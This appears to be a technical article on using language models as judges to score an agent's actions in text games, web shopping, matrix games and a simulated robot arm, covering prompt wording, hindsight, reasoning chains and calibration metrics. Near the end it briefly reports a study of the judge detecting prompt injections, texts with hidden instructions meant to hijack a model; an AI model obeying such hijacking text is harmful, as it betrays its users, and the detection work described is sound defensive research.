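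All six systems showed a larger gap with the progress question. It also put 8 to 16 percentage points more of the subgoal actions at the top of Jev's ranking, depending on how many the trajectory contained. The result is less general than it may look, because the 0.36 figure comes from comparing the clearest cases at either end, and many useful actions, such as walking to the microwave, fall into the middle group. The progress question was also always asked with its two rules, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work without them.

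### The mug trajectory, step by step

Jev's answers to the progress question about the mug in the cabinet show the effect of hindsight. The middle column adds only the game's response to the action.

| Step | Action | Prefix | With the response | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | look around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 5 | go to the cabinet with the cold mug | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
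| 6 | put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 7 | take the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 9 | open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 10 | heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 12 | put the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Given the prefix, Jev scored the mistake at step 6 at 0.79 and the necessary step of opening the microwave at 0.20. It made the same error when choosing actions. Jev had the information it needed about the mug, since the goal asked for a heated one and no step in the transcript had heated it. But "put the mug in the cabinet" matches the words of the task more closely than "open the microwave" does.

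The game's response after step 6 made the error worse by confirming that the mug was in the cabinet, which raised the score to 0.90. Opening the microwave scored high only once the visible trajectory included the heating, at 0.66, and rose to 0.76 with the whole trajectory. The second look around scored low throughout because the transcript already showed that it was a repetition.

Hindsight removed the undeserved credit for putting the cold mug away but did not clearly mark the action as a mistake. It still scored 0.60, more than going to the microwave. The average of all 12 actions was 0.51 with the prefix and 0.62 with the whole trajectory, so the mistake went from 0.28 above average to 0.02 below it.

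Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,849 actions from 167 trajectories. Adding the environment's response moved an action by an average of 1.95 places in Jev's ranking of the trajectory's actions, and adding everything that followed moved it by 3.30. The extra evidence changed the ranking but didn't necessarily improve it.

### Training on the four kinds of score

In the third role, Jev scored every action a model took during training, and the program added those scores to the advantages that GRPO calculates from the outcomes. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is small by current standards (1.5 billion parameters). The researchers trained it with each combination of question and evidence.

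| Training signal | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GRPO + value question, prefix | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| GRPO + progress question, prefix | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| GRPO + value question, hindsight | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| GRPO + progress question, hindsight | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The progress question with hindsight gave the best result in both environments. With the prefix, the choice of question made little difference. The value question with hindsight was the worst of the four on ALFWorld, which makes sense if its answers mostly repeat the outcome that GRPO already uses. On WebShop, it did slightly better than either question with the prefix, possibly because the judge was not shown the final score there. The judge had to estimate how well the product matched the request, which may have added information missing from a reward given only for complete success.

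The advantage on ALFWorld came mainly from tasks with ordered subgoals. The policy trained with the progress question and hindsight succeeded on 86.8% of these tasks, compared with 70.6% to 79.9% for the other three combinations. On tasks with two objects that could be handled in either order, the value question with the prefix did better, with 73.6% success compared with 65.3% for the progress question with hindsight. The progress question with hindsight produced a faster agent, which completed 71.1% of WebShop tasks within ten actions, while the others completed 60.9% to 62.2%.

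A larger, 7-billion-parameter policy also improved. On ALFWorld its success rate was 83.8%, compared with 77.6% for GRPO alone, and on WebShop the two figures were 73.6% and 66.1%. The queries to Jev cost $22 to $30 for each training run that used this combination.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can do tasks poorly itself and still be useful for training another model. Jev completed 14.7% of the ordered tasks, while the small policy trained with its scores completed 86.8%. However, Jev's scores were only part of the training signal. GRPO alone reached 84.5% on the cleaning tasks, of which Jev completed 11.1%. The rise from 72.8% to 82.9% over all tasks is a fairer measure of Jev's contribution.

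Even this comparison is imperfect, because the GRPO figures come from Feng and colleagues' earlier experiments. Those allowed up to 50 steps for each ALFWorld attempt, while the new ones allowed 30, which should favour the old figures if anything. The reported margins of error, about 3 percentage points for the best ALFWorld result, come from running each trained policy three times, so they don't cover the variation between training runs. The difference between 82.9% and 79.0% on ALFWorld is therefore not conclusive by itself. The case is stronger because the same combination also came first on WebShop and had already separated the recorded actions best. Feng and colleagues' own method, which needs no judge, improved on GRPO by a similar amount.

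### Decision models and their base models

The judging experiment also compares two decision models with the general models they are based on. As in the earlier comparison of read-outs, a miss is a subgoal action that is not at the top of the judge's ranking or an idle action that is not at the bottom. All the judges answered the progress question with hindsight.

| Judge | Subgoal actions missed | Idle actions missed |
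|---|---|---|
| Decider | 36.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written numbers | 49.6% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 41.8% | 51.3% |
| OpenAI's decision model | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, written numbers | 54.1% | 78.4% |

Both decision models gave better scores than the numbers their base models wrote. Decider cost about 43% less per score than its base model, Qwen, and OpenAI's decision model cost about 28% less than its base model, GPT-6 Luna.

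Much of Decider's advantage may come from how scores are read from the model. Reading Qwen's token probabilities instead of its written numbers closed 7.8 points of the 13.1-percentage-point gap with Decider on subgoal actions. Read this way, Qwen did better than Decider on idle actions, at about 1.5 times the price. The same check isn't available for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, because the experiment used only its written numbers. Even the best judges missed more than a third of the subgoal actions and half of the idle ones.

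Liu and colleagues point out that both of their environments consist of text and that no attempt lasted more than 30 actions. The best question may be different for tasks such as software engineering, which involve longer attempts and more complicated dependencies. A judge that filters actions while the agent is working also cannot use hindsight, so the researchers consider decision models less suited to that use. The training results are further limited because only one judge, Jev, supplied the scores.

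### Wording the question

The question should depend on how the program will use the score. If the score is used to remove impossible commands, the question should be whether a command is possible. If it is used to credit individual steps after an attempt, the question should be whether each step helped. The value question makes more sense before the outcome is known, and the prompt should then include the number of steps left.

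Each question should cover one judgment about one action. If the question is "Was this action possible and useful?", a low score doesn't show which condition the action failed to meet. Jev accepts several questions at once, so splitting this one is easy, but the second question can't refer to the answer to the first.

It also helps to specify the borderline cases, as the two rules in the progress question do. A designer could add, for example, that an action doesn't count as useful if the agent later has to undo it. That rule is untested, but it addresses the error that remained in the mug trajectory.

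The wording of the task matters as much as the wording of the question. Yang and colleagues compared ALFWorld tasks that list the steps in order ("clean some butterknife and put it in drawer") with tasks that describe only the result ("put a clean butterknife in drawer"). They tested moments when the agent had to do something the task didn't directly mention, such as going to the sink. Jev gave the right next subgoal 100% of the time on ordered tasks and 33% on result-only tasks. It chose the right command 68% of the time on ordered tasks and 6% on result-only tasks.

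The steps should also appear in the order in which the agent has to do them. With "put some butterknife in drawer after cleaning it", Jev chose correctly in 24% of cases, compared with 69% when the task mentioned cleaning first. Li and colleagues found that stating the next subgoal improved Jev's choices on ALFWorld by 16 percentage points, while adding any group of correct facts improved them by at most 5. These experiments tested choices between commands, so the gain for yes/no scores may be different. They also need someone, or some program, to know the right order in advance. (Where nobody does, a separate call can predict the next subgoal before the judge answers.)

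### Laying out the context

A program should pair each observation with the action that followed it, number these steps, and use the number to tell the judge which action to evaluate. Liu and colleagues also told the judge that the result of an action appears in the next observation. Without that explanation, a judge could easily credit the step before or after with heating the mug. For Jev, the context can be a set of named fields, such as "goal" and "history", that the question refers to by name.

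Numeric labels can be confused with numbers in the text. Deußer and colleagues stopped using numbers to label answer options after the label "36" turned up in a question about the element with atomic number 36. ALFWorld's objects have numbers too, so the label "step 3" is safer than "3" in a trajectory that contains "mug 3".

The prompt should include enough history to cover whatever the answer depends on. If it contains only the last two steps, it may not show whether the mug is hot. Li and colleagues found that when earlier observations mattered, accuracy collapsed without the history.

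The program should also show the model what an action leads to, if it can find out. Yang and colleagues ran each available command in a copy of the game and showed Jev the response, along with any commands it made possible. At steps where the wording of the task pointed to the wrong command, Jev's accuracy rose from 36% to 79%. The list of new commands matters because it shows that going to the sink makes cleaning possible. The response alone can mislead, as it did when the game confirmed that the cold mug was in the cabinet. Most real environments have no exact copy to test commands in, but a judge that scores finished attempts doesn't need one, because the consequences have already happened.

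The judge's input should omit some information. Liu and colleagues withheld rewards, success labels and the agent's reasoning. A judge that can read the final reward may just repeat it, and an agent's explanation of why an action was useful is not evidence that the action was useful.

Finally, a program should use the same template for all the actions it compares. Deußer and colleagues tried each template on 20 examples, then froze it before the main test. Even with a fixed template, small differences between individual scores mean little. Yang and colleagues found that repeating an identical request changed Jev's probabilities by 0.04 on average.

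## Letting the model reason before it answers

None of the judges that Liu and colleagues tested wrote any reasoning before scoring an action, including Jev, which gave 0.79 to putting the cold mug in the cabinet. A general model can first reason in writing about whether any step has heated the mug, and the program then reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the reasoning. This may correct the answer, but it also changes the score, because the model has usually written its conclusion before the program reads the probabilities.

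### Five prompts for the cold mug

Each prompt below comes after the goal ("put a heated mug in the cabinet"), the history, and the action to judge ("put mug in cabinet"). The wordings are examples.

| Design | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Answer at once | Would this action help toward the goal? Reply with Yes or No only. Answer: |
| Reason freely, then answer | Would this action help toward the goal? Think step by step, then finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". |
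| Check the preconditions | List everything that must be true before this action can complete the goal. For each item, name the step that shows whether it is true. Then answer Yes or No: would this action help toward the goal? |
| Predict, then judge | Describe the mug right after this action. Which parts of the goal are still missing? Then answer Yes or No: did the action help toward the goal? |
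| Ask both ways | First prompt: Would this action help toward the goal? Second prompt: Would this action be a wasted step? |

Free reasoning relies on the model to generate a step that checks the temperature. The model can easily write that the agent is holding a mug, the cabinet is open and the goal mentions both, then answer "Yes" without checking the temperature.

A list of preconditions makes them harder for a model to overlook, and there is some reason to think models need this help. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on problems that took 2 to 30 actions to solve, and the most frequent failure was choosing an action whose preconditions didn't hold. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) ran another set of planning tests, using worked examples in which the reasoning lists the candidates, checks preconditions,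 verifies effects and only then gives the answer.

The prompt has to ask what must be true for the action to complete the goal. If it asks only for the physical preconditions of putting a mug in a cabinet, the list will be that the agent holds the mug, stands at the cabinet and has opened the door. All of these are true of the cold mug, so a judge could tick every item and wrongly answer "Yes". Longer prompts don't guarantee better results either. In the 2026 planning tests, the most expensive strategies cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without raising average success, and the researchers advise blocking impossible actions with code.

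Predicting the outcome can mislead the model in a similar way. "The mug is now in the cabinet" is a correct prediction that sounds like success, so the prompt also includes a question about what is missing. The prediction may also be wrong. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) showed a model an observation and an action, then had it choose between the true next observation and a random one. Guessing would be right half the time, and the model did relatively poorly. The researchers suggest that this may explain its limited success at choosing actions in web tasks, a dungeon game and robot control. Current models are much stronger, but an unfamiliar environment can still behave in ways that no text describes.

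Asking a question and its opposite can correct for the judge's leaning toward "Yes". Suppose the judge gives 0.79 to "Would this action help?" and 0.70 to "Would it be a wasted step?". These can't both be right, because the two probabilities should sum to 1. In log-odds they are 1.32 and 0.85. If the leaning adds the same amount to both, taking half the difference removes it: (1.32 − 0.85) / 2 = 0.24, which converts to a score of 0.56. This method measures the leaning on the actual action, which an empty prompt does not, but it requires a second question. The two questions must be exact opposites. "Would this action do harm?" would not work as the second question, because some actions, such as taking a second look around the room, neither help nor harm.

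### One chain or many

The program draws a chain of reasoning one token at a time, so a second run may reach a different conclusion. The intended score is an average over all the chains the model might write:

s = Σ P(z) · P(Yes | z)

Here z stands for a chain, P(z) is its probability, and P(Yes | z) is the yes/no score after that chain. The program can't go through every possible chain, so it samples a few and averages their scores.

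Suppose the program draws eight chains of reasoning about the cold mug. Five include the fact that the agent is at the cabinet with the mug in its hand, and they end with a probability of 0.98 for "Yes". The other three include the fact that no step has heated the mug, and they end at 0.03. The average is (5 × 0.98 + 3 × 0.03) / 8 = 0.62, although no single chain gives a score near that. A program that draws only one chain gets 0.98 or 0.03 by chance. The program has to average the probabilities, because averaging the log-odds and converting back would give 0.76, which overstates how often the model ends at "Yes".

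The scores from the eight chains have a standard deviation of 0.49, so the standard error of their average is 0.49 / √8, or about 0.17. That is too large to tell whether the true average is above or below 0.5. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 97 chains.

Chains are also long. Eight 300-token chains for each of the 1,750 questions in a long attempt add up to 4.2 million output tokens, compared with 1,750 for a judge that answers immediately. The 960,000 questions in a large training run would need 2.3 billion output tokens.

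More chains reduce the noise, but they can't correct a mistake that most chains make. In this example the three low scores are correct, but if the true average is 0.62, the agent would put the cold mug in the cabinet even with a thousand chains. The split is still useful, because a program can store it and send questions on which the chains disagree to a stronger model.

Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied how to combine chains when reasoning models compare two texts. They too found that the probabilities after a chain were sharply peaked and added little, so they counted votes for the first text, the second text and a tie. A majority vote treats 5 to 4 the same as 9 to 0. To keep the difference, they used labelled examples to fit a small formula that turns the counts into probabilities. With Gemini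 2.5 Flash, going from 4 chains to 12 reduced this method's error on all eight tasks, while the majority vote's error fell on the two translation tasks and rose on the other six. This is a reason for a yes/no judge to keep the share of "Yes" votes instead of rounding it to a verdict.

An older remedy is to limit how extreme a score can be. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, used a language model to choose the less harmful of two replies. The model's probabilities became training targets for a second model, which then supplied rewards. Without reasoning, the probabilities were fairly well calibrated and worked much better than the same labels rounded to 0 or 1. With reasoning, nearly all of them were close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers noted that getting graded labels would have taken several chains of reasoning per comparison,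 so they clamped the probabilities instead. Clamping them to between 0.2 and 0.8 helped slightly. A range of 0.4 to 0.6 helped more, and they used it for their main results.

Clamping weakens every label, reliable or not. With the narrower range, 0.98 becomes 0.60 and 0.03 becomes 0.40, so a hasty "Yes" about the cold mug gets the same score as a sound "Yes" about opening the microwave. This can be acceptable in training, where the errors of many labels partly cancel out, but it doesn't work for ranking 35 commands, because nearly all of them would tie at one of two values.

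The model can also finish its reasoning by writing a probability. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared written probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs of answers. The average calibration error was 0.12 for written probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. In the top fifth of the scale, the token probabilities averaged 0.98, but the favoured answer won only 61% of the time. The researchers attribute this to token probabilities showing the model's confidence after it has committed to an answer. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that token probabilities ranked actions better, because overconfident probabilities can still rank actions well.

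### Polling a robot's options

Shah, Equi and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation with Large Language Models*, used repeated reasoning and opposite questions together. Their method, Language Frontier Guide (LFG), helps a robot find an object such as a toilet in a building it hasn't seen before. The robot keeps a map, and a program describes in words the groups of objects near the edge of the explored area. It then has GPT-3.5 reason and name the group most likely to lead to the goal. It repeats this ten times, and each group's share of the votes is its positive score. Ten more runs ask which group is least likely to be relevant, which gives a negative score. Each point on the edge of the map gets

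h = 300 · positive − 150 · negative − distance

and the robot heads for the point with the highest value. Six positive votes out of ten and one negative vote are worth 180 − 15 = 165 units of distance. Points more than 2 metres from any described group get no language score, so the robot falls back on going to the nearest one.

The negative question is for cases where no option stands out. If the robot is looking for an oven and sees no hint of a kitchen, the positive votes are spread across the options, but the model can still rule out the bedroom.

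Shah and colleagues tested the method in simulated homes and removed one part at a time.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 68.9% |
| Positive questions only | 64.2% |
| Polling without reasoning | 62.3% |
| Random scores | 61.1% |
| Token probabilities | 60.4% |

Without reasoning, the language model's advice was hardly better than random scores. The low result for token probabilities is harder to interpret, because Shah and colleagues could not combine them with reasoning and because those scores also depended on the wording the program happened to use for each place. Token probabilities scored 8.5 points below the full method, but most of that gap disappears when they are compared with polling without reasoning. The gap therefore probably comes more from the missing reasoning than from using token probabilities as scores.

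One round of evaluation used 30 million tokens and cost about $15. The researchers acknowledge that repeated calls to a cloud model are slow, which limits the method on real robots. GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, so a newer judge may gain less from writing out its reasoning, or may need to do so only for harder questions.

### When reasoning helps a judge

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree on whether reasoning first helps, partly because they compute the score differently. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models rate and compare texts. Averaging over all the possible ratings, weighted by probability, consistently worked better than taking the most likely one. Reasoning often made the judgments worse because it narrowed the distribution of ratings, so the average carried less information.

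Studies that look only at the verdict report better results for reasoning. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt of a judge without reasoning raised accuracy by 4.5 points and took 4.5 times as much computation as reasoning did. Reasoning judges were also less swayed by long-winded answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation that judges normally wrote before their verdict. Most judges became less consistent on clear-cut pairs. On hard pairs, Qwen3-30B became much less stable, while DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, held steady or improved slightly.

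Whether reasoning helps seems to depend more on the kind of question than on the kind of model. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges, with reasoning switched on and off. The gains from reasoning were largest in mathematics and coding, while on questions of safety and knowledge they were small and sometimes negative. In the individual cases the paper examined, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, was redundant when the right choice was obvious, and did harm when it brought in irrelevant considerations.

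By that account, reasoning should help with the cold mug, where the surface of the task points to the wrong answer and the history has to be checked. But all four of these studies judged texts, not an agent's actions. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, came closer. They had judges read attempts in five text environments and write a number from 0 to 1 after every step for how close the agent was to the goal. Their measure of error is

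D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's numbers and the true progress. A perfect judge gets 0, and numbers unrelated to progress get about 0.71.

| Judge | ALFWorld | WebShop | All five environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.395 | 0.403 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 0.370 | 0.356 | 0.349 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.324 |
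| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning effort | 0.366 | 0.374 | 0.322 |

Turning on reasoning helped Qwen overall, most in a simulation of school science experiments, where the error fell from 0.542 to 0.371. In ALFWorld the improvement was modest, equivalent to raising the correlation from 0.69 to 0.73. Giving gpt-oss-20b more room to reason made almost no difference. The judges wrote their scores as numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how reasoning affects a yes/no score.

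Shen and colleagues did better in ALFWorld with a more rigid procedure. Their system, StateFactory, has gpt-oss-20b keep a list of objects and their attributes, such as where a mug is. It keeps a similar list for the goal, and a program measures how closely the two match. This reduced the error in ALFWorld to 0.285 and the average error to 0.297, but StateFactory did worse than the reasoning judge in two of the five environments, a text adventure and a block-stacking puzzle.

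If reasoning helps with only some questions, a program can use it only for those. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared Jev with 16 other judges. When the verdict could be read directly from the text, Jev came within three points of GPT-6 at 0.36% of the price. It fell further behind when the judge had to derive the verdict, as in mathematics, code and logic. The researchers then accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to a reasoning judge. On 1,610 new pairs, this was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 for everything and cost 41% as much. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate router to make a similar choice within a fixed budget.

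The danger in judging actions is a judge that is confident but wrong. A rule that requires reasoning only for scores between 0.3 and 0.7 would accept Jev's 0.79 for the cold mug without reasoning. Li and colleagues also found that confidence was a weaker guide on pairs designed to fool the judge with a misleading style. A command that repeats the task's words may fool a judge in much the same way.

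### Evaluation and simulation

To explain which decisions a judge can make without reasoning, Yang and colleagues distinguish evaluation, where the input contains everything needed to find the right option, from simulation, where the judge has to predict something missing from the input. The same decision can require either, depending on how the program presents it. If the agent is holding a dirty knife and the option reads only "go to sinkbasin 1", the judge has to predict that the sink will make cleaning possible. If the option also lists the cleaning command that becomes available there, evaluation is enough. A judge with hindsight needs less simulation because its input includes the consequences.

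A judge can also get a simulation question right by luck, if the option that looks most relevant happens to be correct. To detect this, Yang and colleagues defined a surface shortcut for each environment in advance. In ALFWorld, the shortcut picks commands that mention an object or place named in the task. The researchers call these commands lures when they are wrong, as with putting the cold mug in the cabinet.

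Jev chose the right answer on 99% of 150 questions that each have an attractive wrong answer. In a familiar question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. The right answer was always one of four options, so Jev only had to check each option against the question.

### Predicting and choosing in separate calls

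Jev did much worse in matrix games, in which two players choose at the same time and a table gives their payoffs. Jev played Row against a rational opponent, Column. These are two of Row's three actions in one game, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

| Row's action | Column plays X | Column plays Y | Column plays Z | Row's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 54, 21 | 2, 9 | 83, 34 | 46.3 |
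| C | 86, 56 | 85, 0 | 62, 99 | 77.7 |

Column gets the most from Z whatever Row does, so a rational Column plays Z. Row should then choose B, which gives Row 83, because Row's other action gives only 12. C is the lure because it has the highest average payoff. Jev gave C a probability of 0.79 and B only 0.13. When the input included Column's move, B's probability rose to 0.96.

The researchers ran 210 games, 90 of which had a lure. In those 90, Jev's accuracy depended on what the program supplied:

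| Input to Jev | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Payoff table | 33% |
| Payoff table and an instruction to reason about Column first | 37–38% |
| Payoff table and Jev's own prediction of Column's move, from a separate call | 94% |
| Payoff table and Column's correct move | 98% |

Jev predicted Column's move correctly 90% of the time when that was the only question, but it didn't use this ability when choosing its own action. In a single call, it chose correctly in 32% of the cases where its separate prediction was right and 35% of the cases where that prediction was wrong, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three actions. When the prediction was added to the input, Jev followed it even when it was wrong, playing the best reply to the mistaken move in 24 of 26 calls.

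Jev's failure when instructed to reason is little evidence about models that do reason. Jev writes no text, so it couldn't work out Column's move in writing before choosing. A general model can write "Column will play Z" in its chain of thought, and its answer can then depend on those words, much as Jev's answer did in the second call. Yang and colleagues tested only Jev and leave open how reasoning would change the result.

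Asking a smaller question in a separate call helps if the judge can answer it, but otherwise gives the judge a wrong premise. Another way to solve these games, for example, is to cross out actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other player does. Jev identified such actions for Column only 19% of the time. When the program wrote Jev's own eliminations into the input, accuracy in the games with lures was 43%, compared with 94% when the eliminations were correct.

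### Simulating household games and a robot arm

In ALFWorld, Jev chose correctly at 99% of the preparatory steps where a command named in the task was right. Where such commands were wrong, it still chose one 56% of the time. When the task listed the steps in order, adding Jev's own prediction of the next subgoal to the input raised its accuracy from 68% to 86%. When the task described only the result, accuracy rose from 6% to only 33%, because Jev usually predicted the wrong subgoal. Giving Jev the correct subgoal instead raised accuracy to 92%.

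Lookahead in a copy of the game, which had helped Jev at single steps, also helped it to finish whole games.

| Information shown with each command | Games solved, out of 134 |
|---|---|
| None | 42 (31%) |
| The game's response | 79 (59%) |
| The response and the commands it makes possible | 116 (87%) |

A second run gave nearly the same results (39, 84 and 117). With the same extra information, a simple rule that chose the option sharing the most words with the task solved only 18 games, so most of the success depended on Jev's judgment of the outcomes. The lookahead took about 3 seconds per decision, compared with 0.4 seconds for the call to Jev. It also covered only one command, and the number of combinations to try grows quickly when a consequence takes several commands to appear.

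The last test used a simulated robot arm that had to bring a box to a marker. At first, Jev set the force of five motors every 0.02 seconds. It failed all 20 attempts and never picked up a box. Yang and colleagues then gave it a list of skills, such as moving above a box, closing the gripper and placing the box at the marker, and used code to compute the movements. Jev now succeeded in 9 of the 20 attempts, about as many as a controller written by hand for this task, which succeeded in 8. Random choices among the skills succeeded in 1.

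They also tried five new instructions, such as putting one box on top of the other. Jev succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts, and the unchanged controller succeeded in 3. This shows that Jev can adapt to a new instruction, which the controller had no way to do. The robot test is weaker evidence about simulation than the games are. The skills supply the physics, but they also replace hundreds of tiny decisions with a few large ones, which alone would make the task much easier.

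Where no copy of the environment exists, Yang and colleagues suggest getting the missing prediction from a larger reasoning model. If one chain of reasoning per step can supply the next subgoal, a 50-step attempt needs 50 chains, while running eight chains for each of 35 candidates at every step would take 14,000. Jev reached 92% with the correct subgoal, so using one chain per step might work about that well in ALFWorld if the reasoning model gets the subgoal right.

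## Testing the scores on labelled cases

A judge that does well on public benchmarks can do badly in the environment where an agent will use it. Deußer and colleagues compared Jev's stated probabilities with how often its answers were right. On 22 sets of multiple-choice questions, the average difference was about 0.03. When Jev chose commands in ALFWorld, the difference was 0.25. It gave its preferred command an average probability of 0.43, but that command matched an expert program's choice only 18% of the time. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the expert searches for objects in a fixed order and other orders may be just as good. But the difference was even larger, 0.40, in a game about crossing slippery ice, where the best moves can be calculated exactly from the rules. An agent's designer therefore needs to test the judge on actions from the agent's own environment.

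### Collecting and labelling actions

The designer first runs the agent and records the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake, because that is where it most needs good advice. If the judge will filter commands, each test case should include every command available in a state. If the judge will grade finished attempts, the test cases need only include the actions the agent took.

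If a program can copy the environment, it can label whether a command is possible by executing it in the copy and checking whether it worked. It is harder to establish whether an action helped. Liu and colleagues counted an ALFWorld action as idle only if it left the game's state unchanged and also either repeated earlier behaviour or got a reply showing that the command had no effect. Because of the second condition, examining a shelf for the first time doesn't count as idle, since it moves nothing but may reveal the mug. Their rules don't settle whether a walk to the microwave helped, so a person has to label such actions by hand. An expert program can provide a good action for every state, but a judge that prefers a different action isn't necessarily wrong.

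Random wrong commands make the test too easy, so it should also include wrong commands that are tempting. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,880 questions about whether using a tool is wise. In 1,256 of them, the same tool appears in one state where it helps and another where it doesn't. A humidifier, for example, suits a very dry room but not a dangerously wet one. A model that knows what a humidifier does but ignores the room will give the same answer both times. For the household agent, an equivalent pair is "put mug in cabinet" with a cold mug and with a hot one.

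Finally, the designer splits the cases into a tuning set, used to choose the wording and the threshold, and a test set, used to measure the result. All actions from the same task should go in the same set, because two actions from the same attempt share most of their history. Dong and colleagues likewise kept each situation and each tool on one side of their split. With 100 useful actions in the test set, a pass rate of 90% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, or more if many of the actions come from the same attempts.

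### Measuring ten actions

The table gives a small example from the attempt in which the agent first put the mug away cold. It shows Jev's answers to the progress question, as Liu and colleagues recorded them, with hand labels that follow the question's two rules. It leaves out two of the 12 actions, the first look around the room and taking the cold mug out again, because their labels are debatable.

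| Action | Helped? | Score from prefix | Score from whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| look around a second time | no | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| go to the coffee machine | yes | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| take the mug | yes | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| go to the cabinet with the cold mug | no | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| put the cold mug in the cabinet | no | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| go to the microwave | yes | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| open the microwave | yes | 0.20 | 0.76 |
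| heat the mug | yes | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| go back to the cabinet | yes | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| put the hot mug in the cabinet | yes | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Discrimination is how well the scores rank useful actions above useless ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a random useful action outscores a random useless one, with ties counting half. Seven useful and three useless actions make 21 pairs. Scores based on the whole trajectory rank the useful action higher in 17 pairs, so their AUC is 17/21 = 0.81. Scores based on the prefix have an AUC of 7/21 = 0.33, worse than the 0.5 expected from random scores.

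Calibration is how closely the scores match how often the actions are useful. To measure it, a program sorts the actions into bins by score and finds the difference between each bin's average score and its share of useful actions. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of actions in each bin. Published tests often use 10 or 15 bins, but ten actions are only enough for two. With the whole trajectory, the two actions that score below 0.5 average 0.34, and half of them are useful. The other eight average 0.72, and 75% are useful. The error is 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 0.06.

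At a given threshold, precision is the share of passing actions that are useful, and recall is the share of useful actions that pass. At a threshold of 0.5, eight actions pass on their whole-trajectory scores and six of them are useful, which gives a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.86. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes both mistakes with the cold mug, but it also removes the walk to the microwave, so recall falls to 0.71.

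The last column of the next table shows the effect of dividing every whole-trajectory score by two.

| Measure | Prefix | Whole trajectory | Whole trajectory, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Calibration error | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Precision at 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | nothing passes |
| Recall at 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0 |

Halving the scores leaves their order unchanged, so the judge ranks actions as well as before, but its scores are badly calibrated and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would reject every action. Conversely, a judge that gave all ten actions a score of 0.7 would have a calibration error of zero, because seven of the ten are useful, but its scores would be no help in choosing between them.

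Deußer and colleagues found a milder case of good ranking with a badly placed threshold. They tested Jev on detecting prompt injections, which are texts with hidden instructions meant to hijack a language model. Its AUC was 0.982, but at a threshold of 0.5 it missed half of the attacks, while raising no false alarms.

### Which use needs which property

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action only needs the judge to rank actions well within each state. An AUC computed over all actions together can be high just because the judge gives higher scores in easy tasks, so the agent's designer should compute the AUC for each state and then average. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking each trajectory's actions separately.

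An agent that discards low-scoring commands needs good ranking across states and a suitable threshold. Calibration matters most when a program uses the score as a probability, for example to weigh the cost of a broken mug against the cost of asking a person. For training, the spread of the scores matters more than their average level if the program subtracts the average anyway. (Before a training run, it is also worth comparing the average scores of useful and idle actions.)

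A single accuracy figure hides these differences. On a test of when to call a tool, Dong and colleagues found that two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, were almost equally accurate, at 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Signal-detection theory separates the ability to tell cases apart, d′, from the threshold for saying yes, c:

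d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here H is the share of useful actions that pass, F is the share of useless actions that pass, and z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A judge that passes 90% of useful actions and 10% of useless ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. A judge that passes 60% of useful actions and 1% of useless ones has a d′ of 2.58 and a c of 1.04, so it distinguishes useful from useless actions about equally well but is much stricter.

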